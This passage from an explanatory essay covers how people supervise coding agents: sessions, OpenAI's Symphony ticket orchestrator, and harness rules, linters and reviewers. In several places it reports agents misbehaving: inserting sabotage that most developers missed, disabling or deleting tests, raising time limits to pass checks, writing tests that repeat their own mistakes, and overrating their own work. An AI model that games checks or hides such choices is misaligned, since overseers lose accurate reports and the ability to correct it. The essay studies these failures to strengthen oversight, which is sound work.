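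Stronger evidence shows that supervisors can miss serious problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Minimal code review accounted for 67% of the failures, and trust built up through routine use accounted for 11%. People can therefore fail to examine a problem even when the interface points it out.

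A loss of skill would matter because knowledge of the task appears to make supervision more effective. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, novices achieved success that could be verified from the transcript, for example through passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in verified success. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, but they can't prove that expertise caused the difference.

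Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans. They present this as a possible failure and give no evidence that it has happened.

### What the proposed remedies would cost

To counter these effects, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose measures for both agent makers and the organisations that use agents. Some make users think before approving, by asking for their own view first or asking them a question at a risky moment. Others reduce the number of decisions, by grouping related actions into one review or letting software check whatever doesn't require judgement. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise without AI, and re-examine past approvals.

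The paper doesn't estimate how long any of this would take, so the times in the table are assumptions, chosen to show the scale. The example is a developer who directs 12 average sessions in an eight-hour day, which makes 48 instructions and 480 actions.

| Measure | Assumed use | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question before approving | 30 seconds for every action | 240 |
| Answer a question before approving | 30 seconds once a session | 6 |
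| Write down one's own view before seeing the agent's plan | 1 minute once a session | 12 |
| Take breaks | 5 minutes every hour | 40 |
| Practise without AI | Half a day a week | 48 |
| Have a colleague re-examine past approvals | 10 minutes for 1 instruction in 20 | 24 |

Answering a question before every action would take half the day, and people would probably start doing it as automatically as they click "approve". The other five measures add up to 130 minutes, or 27% of the day. The time actually lost would be less, because people already take breaks and their work without AI still produces something, but it would still be enough for a team under pressure to drop most of the measures.

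Reviewing actions in groups could save time. If the developer spent 10 seconds on each of 480 requests, the checks would take 80 minutes. Reviewing the combined changes for one minute after each of the 48 instructions would take 48 minutes and show how the changes fit together. Group review suits edits that the developer can undo, but a command that deletes a shared database needs a check before it runs.

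Another proposal is to have the work approved by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. That is hard within a session, because the person who wants the date filter is usually the one giving the instructions. An independent supervisor would have to follow the same session, which could nearly double the human time it takes.

Nobody knows how many mistakes each measure would prevent, so it's hard to say which are worth adopting. One of the paper's proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches, which could help to measure the effect of the others. A team could do this before and after introducing breaks, for example, to see whether the catch rate changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that measuring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff.

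### Correcting a misunderstanding early

Directing a session in person is most clearly useful when the developer can see early that the agent has misunderstood something. In the date filter example, one sentence corrects the mistake, and the agent keeps the rest of its work. The developer didn't have to foresee the mistake when writing the instruction.

The value of an early look depends on how much reading it could save. Suppose it takes 2 minutes, and the finished work would take 10 minutes to read for every hour the agent has run. If the look reveals a misunderstanding in a one-hour run, the developer avoids spending 10 minutes reading a result they would have rejected. Looking early therefore saves time on average if more than one run in five starts with a misunderstanding that is visible at that point. For a six-hour run, which would take an hour to read, the threshold is one in 30.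 This counts only the developer's reading time. An early look is more worthwhile if we also count the agent's wasted hours and the chance that the developer would have accepted the wrong result.

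## Ticket-level control: assigning work through a task board

Somebody has to watch an agent start work to catch a misunderstanding early. Engineers at OpenAI stopped doing this for most routine work because they could follow only a few sessions at once. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, the orchestrator the engineers built instead. People put tickets on a board in Linear, a project-management service. Symphony assigns an agent to every open ticket, and people review the results.

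OpenAI published Symphony in April 2026 as a written specification with one working example. The company doesn't plan to maintain it as a product, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. Other developers have adapted it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* mentions a version for Claude Code that takes its work from GitHub Issues.

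### How Symphony picks a ticket

By default, Symphony reads the board every 30 seconds and runs at most 10 agents at once. It first checks on the running agents, then looks for tickets it can start. If it is below the agent limit, it can start any ticket that has no agent yet and is in an active state ("Todo" or "In Progress", unless the team chooses others). A "Todo" ticket must also have no unfinished blockers, meaning other tickets that have to close first.

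Symphony starts tickets in order of priority, from priority 1, the most urgent, to tickets with no priority, and takes the oldest first within each priority. Suppose one slot is free and four tickets are waiting: one from January with no priority, two with priority 2, created on Monday and Tuesday, and one with priority 1 that is blocked by unfinished work. Symphony starts Monday's ticket. The January ticket may never start if more urgent work keeps arriving, because Symphony compares age only among tickets of equal priority.

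A person can therefore direct ten agents by setting priorities and moving cards, without opening a session. But Symphony relies only on the board, so if two tickets will change the same file and nobody has linked them, their agents may start at the same time.

### What the agent receives

Symphony creates a separate folder for each ticket and starts the agent inside it. A script supplied by the team usually fills the folder with a copy of the code, so two agents can edit the same file without overwriting each other's work, though their changes may still conflict when merged. The folder is not a security barrier, and each team decides whether to restrict its agents further.

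The agent's first instructions come from WORKFLOW.md, a file the team keeps with its code. The top of the file holds settings such as the number of slots. The rest is a template that Symphony fills in with the ticket's title, description, labels and other details. Symphony can also insert the attempt number, so the team can include an instruction for agents on a second attempt to continue from the existing work. When the team edits the file, later runs use the new version.

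The ticket details listed in the specification don't include comments. If a developer answers a question in a comment, the agent will see the answer only if it checks the comments. *opensymphony 1.3.3*, a third-party version of Symphony, includes an instruction in WORKFLOW.md for agents to read the latest comments before handing over a pull request.

### Running, retrying and stopping

When the agent stops, Symphony checks the ticket. If it is still in an active state, Symphony tells the agent to continue, up to 20 times in one session, and then queues a new session. To finish, an agent has to move the ticket to another state.

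If the agent crashes, works for more than an hour without completing a turn, or shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony ends the run and tries again. Kotliarskyi and colleagues give a formula for the wait before retry number n:

delay = min(10 seconds × 2^(n − 1), 5 minutes)

The first five waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and every later one is 5 minutes. The growing delay gives a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, time to pass, but it doesn't help with a permanent fault. The formula doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a ticket that fails immediately because a password is missing would restart about 100 times in eight hours.

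Each team also decides whether Symphony passes an agent's question to a person, resolves it automatically or ends the run. The run can't wait forever for an answer. The specification's example for trusted environments approves all commands and file changes automatically and treats a request for human input as a failure. Symphony then retries with the same ticket, which still doesn't contain the answer. If an agent asks whether a date range includes its last day, it makes no progress, but it can finish if it guesses.

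People can stop a run by moving its ticket. Symphony notices the change the next time it reads the board:

| Where the ticket goes | What happens to the agent | What happens to its folder |
|---|---|---|
| Another active state | It continues | It stays |
| A closed state, such as "Done" or "Cancelled" | Symphony stops it | Symphony deletes it |
| Any other state, such as "Backlog" or "Human Review" | Symphony stops it | It stays |

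A developer can do this from a phone, and it normally takes effect within about half a minute. If Symphony can't reach Linear, the agents keep running.

Changing the ticket's text is less effective. Symphony updates its own copy but doesn't send the new description to the running agent, only a short instruction to continue. Unless the agent rereads the ticket, the developer has to move the ticket out of the active states, wait for the run to stop, and move it back. The next session then starts with the new text.

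### Handing the work to a person

Symphony only reads the board, and the agent usually moves the ticket to "Human Review", following the instructions in WORKFLOW.md. In *opensymphony*, the agent must first complete every test the ticket asks for, respond to all review comments and wait for the automatic checks to pass. An agent that is blocked because it lacks a tool or a permission also moves its ticket to "Human Review", with a note on what is missing and what a person has to do. Reviewers therefore can't assume that everything in the column is finished.

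According to the README in a copy of the *Symphony* repository, agents supply "proof of work": the results of automatic checks, review feedback, an analysis of the change's complexity, and a video of the feature in use. At OpenAI, a product manager and a designer file feature requests themselves and get back a review packet that includes a video of the feature. They can use the video to judge whether the feature does what they meant, but they can't tell from it what else the agent changed in the code.

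By default, "Human Review" is not an active state, so moving a ticket there frees a slot and Symphony starts the next ticket. The scheduling rules don't account for how many tickets are waiting for review. If ten agents each finish one ticket an hour and each review takes 15 minutes, they create two and a half hours of review work every hour.

The settings in *opensymphony* could limit this backlog. They allow four agents and count "Human Review" as active, so an agent keeps checking for a decision after handing over its work. Tickets awaiting review can then take up agent slots, so new work starts more slowly when reviewers fall behind.

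### Tickets that wait for other tickets

Kotliarskyi and colleagues illustrate dependencies with two changes to a web application: an upgrade of React, the library its interface uses, and a migration to Vite, a tool that turns source code into the files a browser loads. The team made the migration a blocker of the upgrade, so agents started on React only after the migration was complete. If they had started earlier, they might have spent time making the new version of React work with a build tool the team was about to drop.

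For a large feature, the team may ask an agent to study the code and the company's messages and notes, then write a plan. Once people are happy with the plan, the agent breaks it into tickets and marks which ones depend on others. The tickets form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the dependencies never leads back to the same ticket. If they formed a loop, each ticket in it would wait for another and none could start. Agents can work at the same time on tickets that don't depend on each other, directly or through other tickets.

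Someone who approves such a graph needs to look for missing arrows as well as wrong ones, because a missing arrow lets an agent start too early. An unnecessary arrow delays work. By default, Symphony treats a blocker as finished once it is in any closed state, including "Cancelled", so cancelling the Vite migration would release the React upgrade. Symphony also applies this rule only to tickets in "Todo", so it can start a blocked ticket that someone drags to "In Progress".

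Slow reviews also cause longer delays when tickets depend on each other. By default, a ticket in "Human Review" still blocks the tickets that depend on it. Suppose six tickets each take an agent one hour and then wait four hours for a reviewer. If they are independent, all six can be finished in five hours. If each depends on the one before, they take 30 hours, 24 of them spent waiting for a reviewer. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the tickets that block the most other work.

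### Tickets that agents write

Agents at OpenAI also add tickets. While writing or reviewing code, an agent may notice a slow database query or a better way to organise a component. If fixing it falls outside the current ticket, the agent files a new one for the team to evaluate and schedule later. Agents then carry out many of these follow-ups.

Filing a follow-up ticket keeps each change small and keeps the observation from getting lost in a session log. In *opensymphony*, a follow-up needs a title, a description, acceptance criteria and a link to the ticket that led to it. It goes into "Backlog", where agents may not touch it until a person moves it to "Todo". But Symphony's specification leaves board changes to the agent and its instructions. If a team let agents file follow-ups straight into "Todo", agents would start work that no person had chosen.

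Even with a backlog, somebody has to sort the proposals. Suppose agents finish 40 tickets a day and file one follow-up for every two. Twenty proposals then arrive each day, and at three minutes each they take an hour to judge. Accepted proposals become tickets that lead to further proposals. If each finished ticket leads to r accepted follow-ups on average, one original ticket eventually produces this many tickets, including itself:

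total tickets = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, each original ticket becomes two tickets in total. At 0.8 it becomes five, and at 1 or above the board never empties. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't report how many follow-ups their agents filed or how many the team accepted. A team can keep r down by rejecting more proposals, but it still has to spend time reading them.

One way to sort tickets is to label each one. Addy Osmani, who writes about software engineering, describes four labels used at Warp, a company that makes coding tools: ready to implement, ready to specify, needs information, and wait. The label triggers the next agent, and sessions pick up only tickets marked as ready. A person can therefore put off a reasonable idea, such as a follow-up that isn't urgent, without rejecting it.

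### The reported 500% rise in merged changes

Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that the number of merged pull requests at "some teams at OpenAI" rose by 500% in the first three weeks, to six times the previous number. OpenAI measured this itself, and the trade press repeated the figure without an independent check.

The post doesn't identify the teams or say how many pull requests they merged before, so the 500% increase could be a rise from 5 a week to 30 or from 100 to 600. The post may also mention only the teams with the largest increases, and it doesn't compare them with similar teams that kept working in sessions. Three weeks is too short to show whether the pace lasted or how many of the changes later needed repair.

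The figure also doesn't measure the value of the changes it counts. Some tickets at OpenAI lead to several pull requests, so the count can grow faster than the number of finished tasks. The engineers began trying ideas they would previously have skipped, because starting one now took so little effort. The explorations they threw away wouldn't appear among the merged changes, but the ones they kept may have been worth less on average than the work they used to choose more carefully.

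The post also doesn't give the time spent on review. A team that used to review for an hour a day would need six hours a day to give six times as many pull requests the same attention. The increase is good evidence that Symphony removed an obstacle to starting and merging work at those teams, but it doesn't show whether people examined each change as carefully as before.

### What OpenAI gave up

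Engineers who moved to tickets could no longer correct an agent during its run, and the result sometimes "completely missed the mark". When that happened, the team improved its tests, tools and documentation instead of repairing the result by hand, so that later agents would be more likely to succeed.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues say they lose almost nothing when an attempt is wrong, since it still provides information and they can discard it. This is plausible when the failure is obvious. If a designer asks for a new menu and the video shows a broken one, rejecting it takes seconds. A wrong result that looks right takes as much work to review as a good one, and it causes further problems if somebody merges it.

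The team still uses interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and for work that needs strong judgement and expertise. A task usually suits a ticket if the person can describe in advance how to recognise a correct result, as in "The export must include every sale". A request like "Make the report easier to understand" fits an interactive session better, because people may discover what they want only after seeing a few attempts.

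OpenAI also found that it had controlled the agents' steps too tightly. In early versions, Codex only edited the code, and ordinary software pushed the changes and ran the tests in a fixed order. This kept agents from doing other work they were capable of, such as opening several pull requests for one task or responding to review comments. The team gave them tools for using GitHub and reading test logs, and began assigning them objectives instead of a fixed sequence of steps. Agents can now also close old pull requests or report which work the team completed and which it abandoned.

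The scheduler still starts and stops agents by fixed rules, but agents now decide more of what they do in between. The ticket therefore matters more, because an agent that can choose its own steps can reach the stated goal in a way nobody wanted.

### Writing a ticket for an unwatched run

Imagine a ticket that reads "Sales export is broken for big customers, please fix." In a session, the developer could explain which customers and what "broken" means when the agent asks. For an unwatched run, the ticket has to answer those questions beforehand:

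| Part | Text of the new ticket | Bad outcome it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | On the test account Large Shop, which has 120,000 sales, the export button shows an error after 30 seconds. Accounts with fewer than 50,000 sales work. | The agent fixes a different fault |
| Scope | Change only the sales export. If other exports have the same fault, file a ticket. | The agent rewrites every export in one large change |
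| Acceptance criteria | The file for Large Shop contains all 120,000 sales. Columns and number formats stay the same. With a date filter on, the file contains only sales in that range, including the last day. | The download works but leaves out sales |
| Forbidden changes | Do not raise the server's time limit, alter the database tables, or edit or delete existing tests. | A longer time limit hides the fault until a bigger customer arrives |
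| Required evidence | Provide a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, the row count for Large Shop, a comparison of old and new files for a small account, and a list of anything you could not check. | The reviewer has only the agent's summary to go by |
| When to stop | If you cannot meet the criteria without a forbidden change, explain why and move the ticket to "Human Review". | The agent invents a workaround |

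The forbidden changes are the hardest part of the ticket to write, because the developer has to think of shortcuts that would satisfy the criteria, such as raising the time limit for Large Shop. The required evidence saves time later, since a reviewer can check a row count in seconds. The work still needs a review, because the same agent wrote the code and produced the evidence.

The WORKFLOW.md in *opensymphony* requires agents to reproduce the fault before changing any code and to copy the ticket's test requirements into a checklist as mandatory items. Agents also add their own acceptance criteria. If the ticket supplies no criteria, the agent checks its work only against those it wrote itself, so it can complete the whole list after solving the wrong problem. Agents end the checklist with notes on anything that confused them, which are a good place for a reviewer to start.

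A detailed ticket isn't always worth the effort. Suppose it takes 12 minutes longer to write than a vague one, and the developer spends 30 minutes reading and explaining after a failed attempt. The extra detail saves time if it prevents a failure in more than two out of five cases. If a failed attempt takes only five minutes to deal with, the detail never saves the developer time, although it may still be worthwhile if a mistake could harm customers.

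*We have a Slopware Factory*, from the error-tracking company Sentry, describes a case where a vague request was enough. An employee asked the company's agent to remove an experimental task board without saying where the code was, and the agent found it through earlier conversations. He glanced at the pull request, approved it and let it merge automatically. The job took him five minutes and cost $1.32. He expected the agent had missed a few references to the board, but the risk was low. He also writes that similar requests sometimes produce "utter garbage", and that he wouldn't have heard about failed tests, because the agent decides whether to deal with them.

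Some people think that writing detailed tickets is a sign of an unfinished system. In *Designing Software for Software Factories*, Shrivu argues that a true software factory must work from customers' raw requests and bug reports, without a product manager scoping each one. People would step in only to review work at certain stages and to take over when the process fails.

*How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs*, from the security company Abnormal, follows one ticket through the company's system, Nora. A support engineer reported at 08:48 that a customer's dashboard stayed empty after a search. By 09:02, Nora had suggested three fixes and recommended the smallest. At 12:29, it posted a plan that named the two files to change, the test command, the team that should review the work, and what the change would not touch. A coding agent then made the change in under eight minutes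 and added seven tests. Two engineers approved the change, and it was merged at 13:35.

Nora's plan contained much of what a person would otherwise have put in the ticket, but some of that knowledge came from people. Nearly 40 employees had already written 88 short files on where important code is, which product decisions are final and whom to ask. Many tickets share these files, so people didn't have to repeat the information in each one.

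Abnormal also reports that Nora has researched more than 18,000 tickets and, since late April, merged more than 360 pull requests. The merged pull requests equal about 2% of the tickets, but this isn't a success rate, because only some teams let Nora write code and a bug report may not require a code change. Still, a system can investigate far more requests than it turns into merged changes.

### One agent as the only contact

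A person can also have an agent manage the board. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes how he runs Cindori, a one-person company that makes Mac apps. He used to keep several sessions open, copy bug reports between them and remember which agent was changing which code. Now he talks mainly to orchestrating agents. Each is responsible for one area, such as an app or customer support, and does none of the building. It starts a separate session for each outcome, tracks its progress and chooses which decisions to leave to Groth. Another orchestrator above these assigns new work to the right area, follows up on stalled work and sends him a summary each morning.

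Symphony's scheduler applies fixed rules, while an orchestrating agent uses judgement. The agent can detect that two customers have reported the same fault, or that a request is too vague to start, but it can also misjudge either of these. The first version of Symphony used a similar agent, a Codex session that watched the board and created other agents. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that it worked but wasn't especially reliable. Groth also had mixed results with Codex and still often went into individual sessions. He says the arrangement worked much better after he moved it to Claude Opus 5.5.

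In the two weeks after the move, the company's code received 5,001 commits, which are saved sets of changes. Backdrop, one of the apps, received 2,028, compared with 363 from January to early September. Groth used to work for a day or more before saving a commit, so the comparison overstates the growth in useful work. Pull requests are a better measure of the demand on his attention. Sensei, another app, merged 662 in five days, or about 132 a day. At three minutes each, checking them would have taken him more than six and a half hours a day for that app alone. A fresh agent reviews the changes, and Groth sees mostly what the orchestrators pass on.

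Each summary between the agent and Groth can leave something out. Suppose an agent fixes the export by raising the server's time limit. It reports "export fixed", the orchestrator for that app reports "three customer bugs fixed", and the morning summary mentions no problems. All three reports are accurate, but Groth never learns about a choice he might have rejected. If each step hypothetically passed on 90% of what he would want to know, about 73% would reach him after three steps, and every added layer would increase the loss.

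Instructions can also lose detail when an orchestrator passes them to other agents. If Groth asks for a faster export with the same columns, the orchestrator may leave out the column requirement. The agent doing the work can then follow its instructions exactly and still produce the wrong file. If Groth had written the ticket himself, he could compare the result with his own instructions.

Groth can inspect the work directly instead of relying on the summaries, because every piece of work has its own visible session and branch, and GitHub keeps a shared record of issues and pull requests. He doesn't say how often the morning summary has left out something important. To find out, he would have to open some of the work it didn't mention.

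## Harness-level control: changing the rules, tests and tools agents work under

Suppose Groth opened work his morning summary hadn't mentioned and found that an agent had fixed the export by raising the server's time limit. He could tell the agent to undo the change, which would repair one export. He could also add a check that rejects any change to the time limit unless a person has approved it. The check would apply to every agent that later works on the app, including those whose work he never opens.

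The second response is harness-level control, in which the person changes what caused the failure instead of repairing the output. In *Harness engineering* (2026), OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo describes a team that worked this way for five months. He reports that getting the agent to try harder was almost never the solution to a failure, so the engineers asked what the agent was missing, such as a tool, a document or a rule, and had Codex add it.

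### From review comment to automatic check

Suppose the sales report converts foreign sales into euros using exchange rates from an outside service. An agent writes code that requests the rates and waits indefinitely for an answer. A reviewer realises that the page will freeze whenever the service is down, and asks the agent to add a time limit and try again if the service doesn't answer. The agent does so, but the comment affects only that pull request. Two weeks later, another agent makes the same mistake in code that gets shipping prices from a different service.

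The reviewer now adds a guideline to the team's reliability document saying that every request to an outside service needs a five-second time limit and two retries, and that a shared function called callService provides both. Agents that read the document will probably follow it, but some won't read it and others will lose track of it. In *Harness Engineering*, a talk about the same way of working, Lopopolo points out that coding tools condense the history of long sessions, so early instructions can be lost.

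To catch these cases, the reviewer has an agent write a rule for the team's linter, a program that examines code without running it. The rule flags any request to an outside service that bypasses the shared function. Its error message might read: "Direct request to an outside service. Use callService, which sets a five-second limit and retries twice. See the reliability guide for examples." The linter runs while the agent works, so the agent can read the message, replace the request and run the linter again without involving the reviewer. Lopopolo describes a lint rule of this kind, and his team writes its error messages as repair instructions.

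The error message also saves space because it appears only when an agent breaks the lint rule, while a guideline takes up part of the agent's instructions even when it doesn't apply. Lopopolo uses this to control when agents receive requirements. For example, an agent can freely build a trial version of a screen before the linter makes it split the screen into smaller components.

In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) uses several controls to prevent one kind of failure. In his example, an agent disables a test by commenting it out, and he merges the change by accident. He then adds a line to AGENTS.md, a check that searches each change for two common commands that skip tests, and an instruction for a reviewing agent to block commented-out tests. The search would miss tests that were only commented out, so the reviewing agent has to find them.

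Osmani wants every agent mistake to lead to a permanent change. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends improving the harness when a problem has occurred several times. Her threshold works better for minor faults, since each new rule needs maintenance and an agent may never repeat an odd mistake. A fault that could delete customer data justifies a change after one occurrence.

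### Guides and sensors

Böckeler divides a harness into guides and sensors in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on software author Martin Fowler's website. Guides steer the agent before it acts, and sensors check what it has done and help it correct itself. In the example above, the reliability document is a guide and the lint rule is a sensor. A team with only guides never finds out whether they work, while agents with only sensors keep making the same mistakes and having to correct them.

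Both can rely on ordinary programs or on a language model's judgement:

| | Ordinary program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A script that creates new report pages with the shared calendar already in place | The reliability document, which the agent has to read and interpret |
| Sensor | The lint rule for outside services | A reviewing agent that looks for anything that could freeze a page |

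Ordinary programs that check code finish in milliseconds or seconds and give reliable results, so a team can run them on every change. A language model costs more to run and may give different verdicts on the same code, but it can detect that two functions with different names do the same job.

Böckeler checked these sensors against a list of common agent failures. Programs reliably catch duplicated code, missing tests and breaches of the architecture. Language models catch some redundant tests and overcomplicated solutions. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed fault, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction, and no sensor can show that software is correct if nobody clearly specified what they wanted. A harness is therefore better at controlling how agents build software than at ensuring the software does the right thing.

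How easily a team can build a harness also depends on the code it starts with. If the programming language makes developers declare what kind of data each function accepts, the team already has one sensor. If the code has clear boundaries between its parts, the team can write rules about those boundaries. Old code often lacks both, so Böckeler concludes that the harness is "most needed where it is hardest to build".

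### OpenAI's experiment with no hand-written code

Lopopolo's team began in late August 2025 with an empty code base and a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Codex wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the first AGENTS.md. After five months, Lopopolo reported about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers did most of this work, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, as had some outside testers.

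Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests comes to about 670 lines each. An engineer reading at the 20 to 40 lines a minute given in Blake Crosley's blog post would need one to two hours a day to read their share once. The actual time would be longer, because agents later replaced some of the lines they had written. Even so, the team could probably have read most of the code once, although understanding it would have taken longer, but it chose to spend the time on the harness. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing.

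Progress was slower than expected at first, which Lopopolo attributes to missing tools and structure. One early mistake was to put all the instructions in a single large AGENTS.md. The file left less room in the agents' context for the task and the code, and gave so many rules equal weight that agents couldn't tell which mattered. It also went out of date quickly and was hard to check automatically.

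The team replaced it with a map, a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and product specifications. Agents open only the documents they need. With a similar map, an agent working on the sales report could read the documents about report pages and skip the ones on payments. The team also adds decisions made in chats to the folder so that agents can find them.

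As output grew, the people who tested the product became the bottleneck. The team let Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and take screenshots, so an agent can reproduce a fault, repair it and confirm that it is gone. Agents can also search the application's logs and performance measurements, so an engineer can ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds and leave the agent to measure the startup time. Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

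The code for each area of the product has the same layers in the same order, from data types through data access and business logic to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction, so code that reads the database can't rely on code that draws a screen. Linters and structural tests reject violations, but agents have considerable freedom within a layer. By the time of his talk, Lopopolo counted 750 separate packages of code, which let an agent make most changes without understanding the whole product.

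Agents still copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down principles, such as using shared functions instead of near-identical copies. Agents now regularly search the code for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo also describes setting aside one day a week to turn recurring review complaints into documents, checks and specialised reviewing agents.

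All the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Lopopolo estimates that building the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built it by hand for comparison. He doesn't report how many faults reached users or how many hours went into the harness. He warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and says OpenAI doesn't yet know how the architecture will hold up over years. Five months is too short to tell, because the worst effects of poor structure often appear when a team has to change something it had long taken for granted.

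In *Harness Engineering*, her first response to the post, Böckeler (2026) noted that OpenAI has a vested interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. She also found no account in the post of how the team verified that the product did what it should, because the measures it describes mainly protect the code's internal quality. Agents can test behaviour using the browser and the measurements, but somebody still has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

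A comparison that held the model constant gives better evidence that the harness matters. Osmani reports that a team led by Viv Trivedy moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by changing only the harness. The ranks don't show how much the score improved, and benchmark tasks have more precise goals than most customers' requests.

### Why OpenAI has few checks before merging

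OpenAI's project has few checks that can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with little output.

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and finds a serious fault in one change out of 20. Reviewers then spend an average of five hours to find each one. If an agent can repair the fault after the merge with ten minutes of human help, reviewing every change before the merge is a poor use of their time. Changes waiting for review also cause conflicts, because other agents keep altering the same code. But if the fault would send wrong invoices to 2,000 customers, catching it before the merge is well worth five hours of review.

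Böckeler gives the opposite advice, to check as early as possible, because faults take less work to fix when a team finds them sooner. Fast checks are compatible with both approaches, since a linter that runs while the agent is working catches faults early without delaying finished changes. The approaches conflict over slow checks, especially reviews by people, where the better choice depends on how much harm a fault can do before someone corrects it.

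A team can undo a change to the code, but that doesn't restore deleted customer records, recall an email or erase copies that outsiders made of customers' addresses exposed in a log. Osmani recommends scripts that block destructive commands and require approval before an agent changes the main version of the code. OpenAI's team could take more risks because its product was an internal trial version. The same faults would do much more harm at a bank that copied the team's policy.

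Faults found late also take more work to correct, even when a team can undo them. OpenAI's team merged about 14 pull requests per working day, so if someone finds a fault after a week, about 70 later changes are already in place. After three months, there are about 900. If one in ten of them relied on the faulty code, correcting it would affect seven changes in the first case and 90 in the second. The daily clean-up runs limit this spread, but only for faults that agents can recognise. A sales report that leaves out refunds, for example, may look normal until the accountants close the year.

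A team can therefore let most changes through quickly and require a review for those that delete data, move money, expose personal information or alter how the company calculates its accounts. It needs to identify these changes by something an agent can't easily get wrong, such as which files or databases they affect. An agent that classifies its own changes may misjudge their risk if it has misunderstood its task.

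### Rules that go out of date or conflict

Rules and checks need maintenance too. If a team replaces its shared calendar but leaves the old rules and checks in place, an agent that follows an outdated rule will use the old calendar, and a reviewer may notice. An outdated check does more damage, because it rejects pages that use the new calendar and its error message includes instructions to bring the old one back.

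OpenAI uses programs to check that its documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. A mismatch doesn't show whether the document or the code is wrong. If agents have gradually stopped following a deliberate rule, rewriting the document to match the code would replace the rule with their mistake, so someone who knows why the rule exists has to decide which to correct.

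Rules can also contradict each other. One may limit file length while another requires all the code for a report to stay together. Both are reasonable, but an agent writing the code for a long report has to break one, and people may never learn how it chose. Böckeler leaves open how far to trust agents with such trade-offs.

Adding a rule after each failure makes these problems worse. Two new rules a week add up to about 100 in a year, while Osmani cites the company HumanLayer, which keeps its whole instruction file under 60 lines. Moving rules into automatic checks shortens the file, but the team still has to maintain the checks.

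Osmani removes a rule when a more capable model makes it redundant. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too soon when it seemed to be running out of room for more text, so he built software to counteract this. The later Opus 4.6 largely didn't have this problem, and the software became unnecessary. A team can test whether a rule is still needed by switching it off for a while, provided the failure it prevents is harmless enough to risk.

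A sensor that never reports a problem is harder to judge because, as Böckeler notes, the work may be good or the sensor may be unable to detect what is wrong. The developer could find out which by planting a fault. For the lint rule, this could be a direct request to an outside service, which the linter should flag. Mutation testing does this systematically for ordinary tests. A program makes small deliberate errors in the code and counts how many the tests catch.

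### Passing the checks without doing the job

A check usually measures something simpler than what its author wanted. Osmani's AGENTS.md instruction is to delete or fix tests instead of commenting them out. An agent whose change breaks a test can obey by deleting the test, which is worse than commenting it out because a commented-out test is still there to restore.

The lint rule for outside services could even cause a fault. Suppose an agent has to send a payment request through callService, which gives up after five seconds and tries again. If the payment company charges the customer but takes six seconds to answer, the customer pays twice. The linter accepts this code, but would have rejected a direct request that charged the customer only once. The reviewer wrote the rule with exchange rates in mind, where a second request does no harm.

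Another risk is that agents may repeat their own mistakes in the checks they write. An agent that filters sales by the wrong date may also write a test that expects the wrong date, and the test will pass. In OpenAI's experiment, Codex wrote the tests, the linters and most of the review comments as well as the product. Böckeler finds that people who give agents a lot of freedom put great faith in AI-written tests, which she considers not yet good enough to justify that faith.

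Having a separate agent evaluate the work helps in part. Anthropic found that agents consistently judge their own work too favourably, and Osmani reports that the company got better results from a separate evaluator. But a second agent given the same ambiguous ticket may misread it in the same way. A person can guard against this by supplying an answer that doesn't depend on either agent. For the date filter, a developer could pick ten sales, work out the correct total for March by hand, and require human approval for any change to that figure. Some of Böckeler's colleagues get good results from approving examples of correct output, which tests then compare with the real output, but she says this suits some kinds of software better than others.

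OpenAI also lets agents postpone or reject review comments. When agents had to address every comment, Lopopolo says, they could get bogged down in minor points. This discretion is reasonable for comments about style, but it would also let the agent that wrote the code overrule a warning about a possible data leak. A team therefore needs some checks that agents can't dismiss.

Agents write guides, such as plans, as well as checks. Lopopolo warns that approving a plan without reading it can commit an agent to bad instructions. If a plan will determine much of the work, he wants a person to review it carefully as a separate document. Otherwise, he would rather give the agent a well-written ticket and no plan.

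### Mollick's objection that agents can organise themselves

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, used to think people would have to design how agents work together, much as they build a company. In October 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he had been wrong, citing the "bitter lesson", the repeated finding in AI that better models and more computation outdo elaborate human design.

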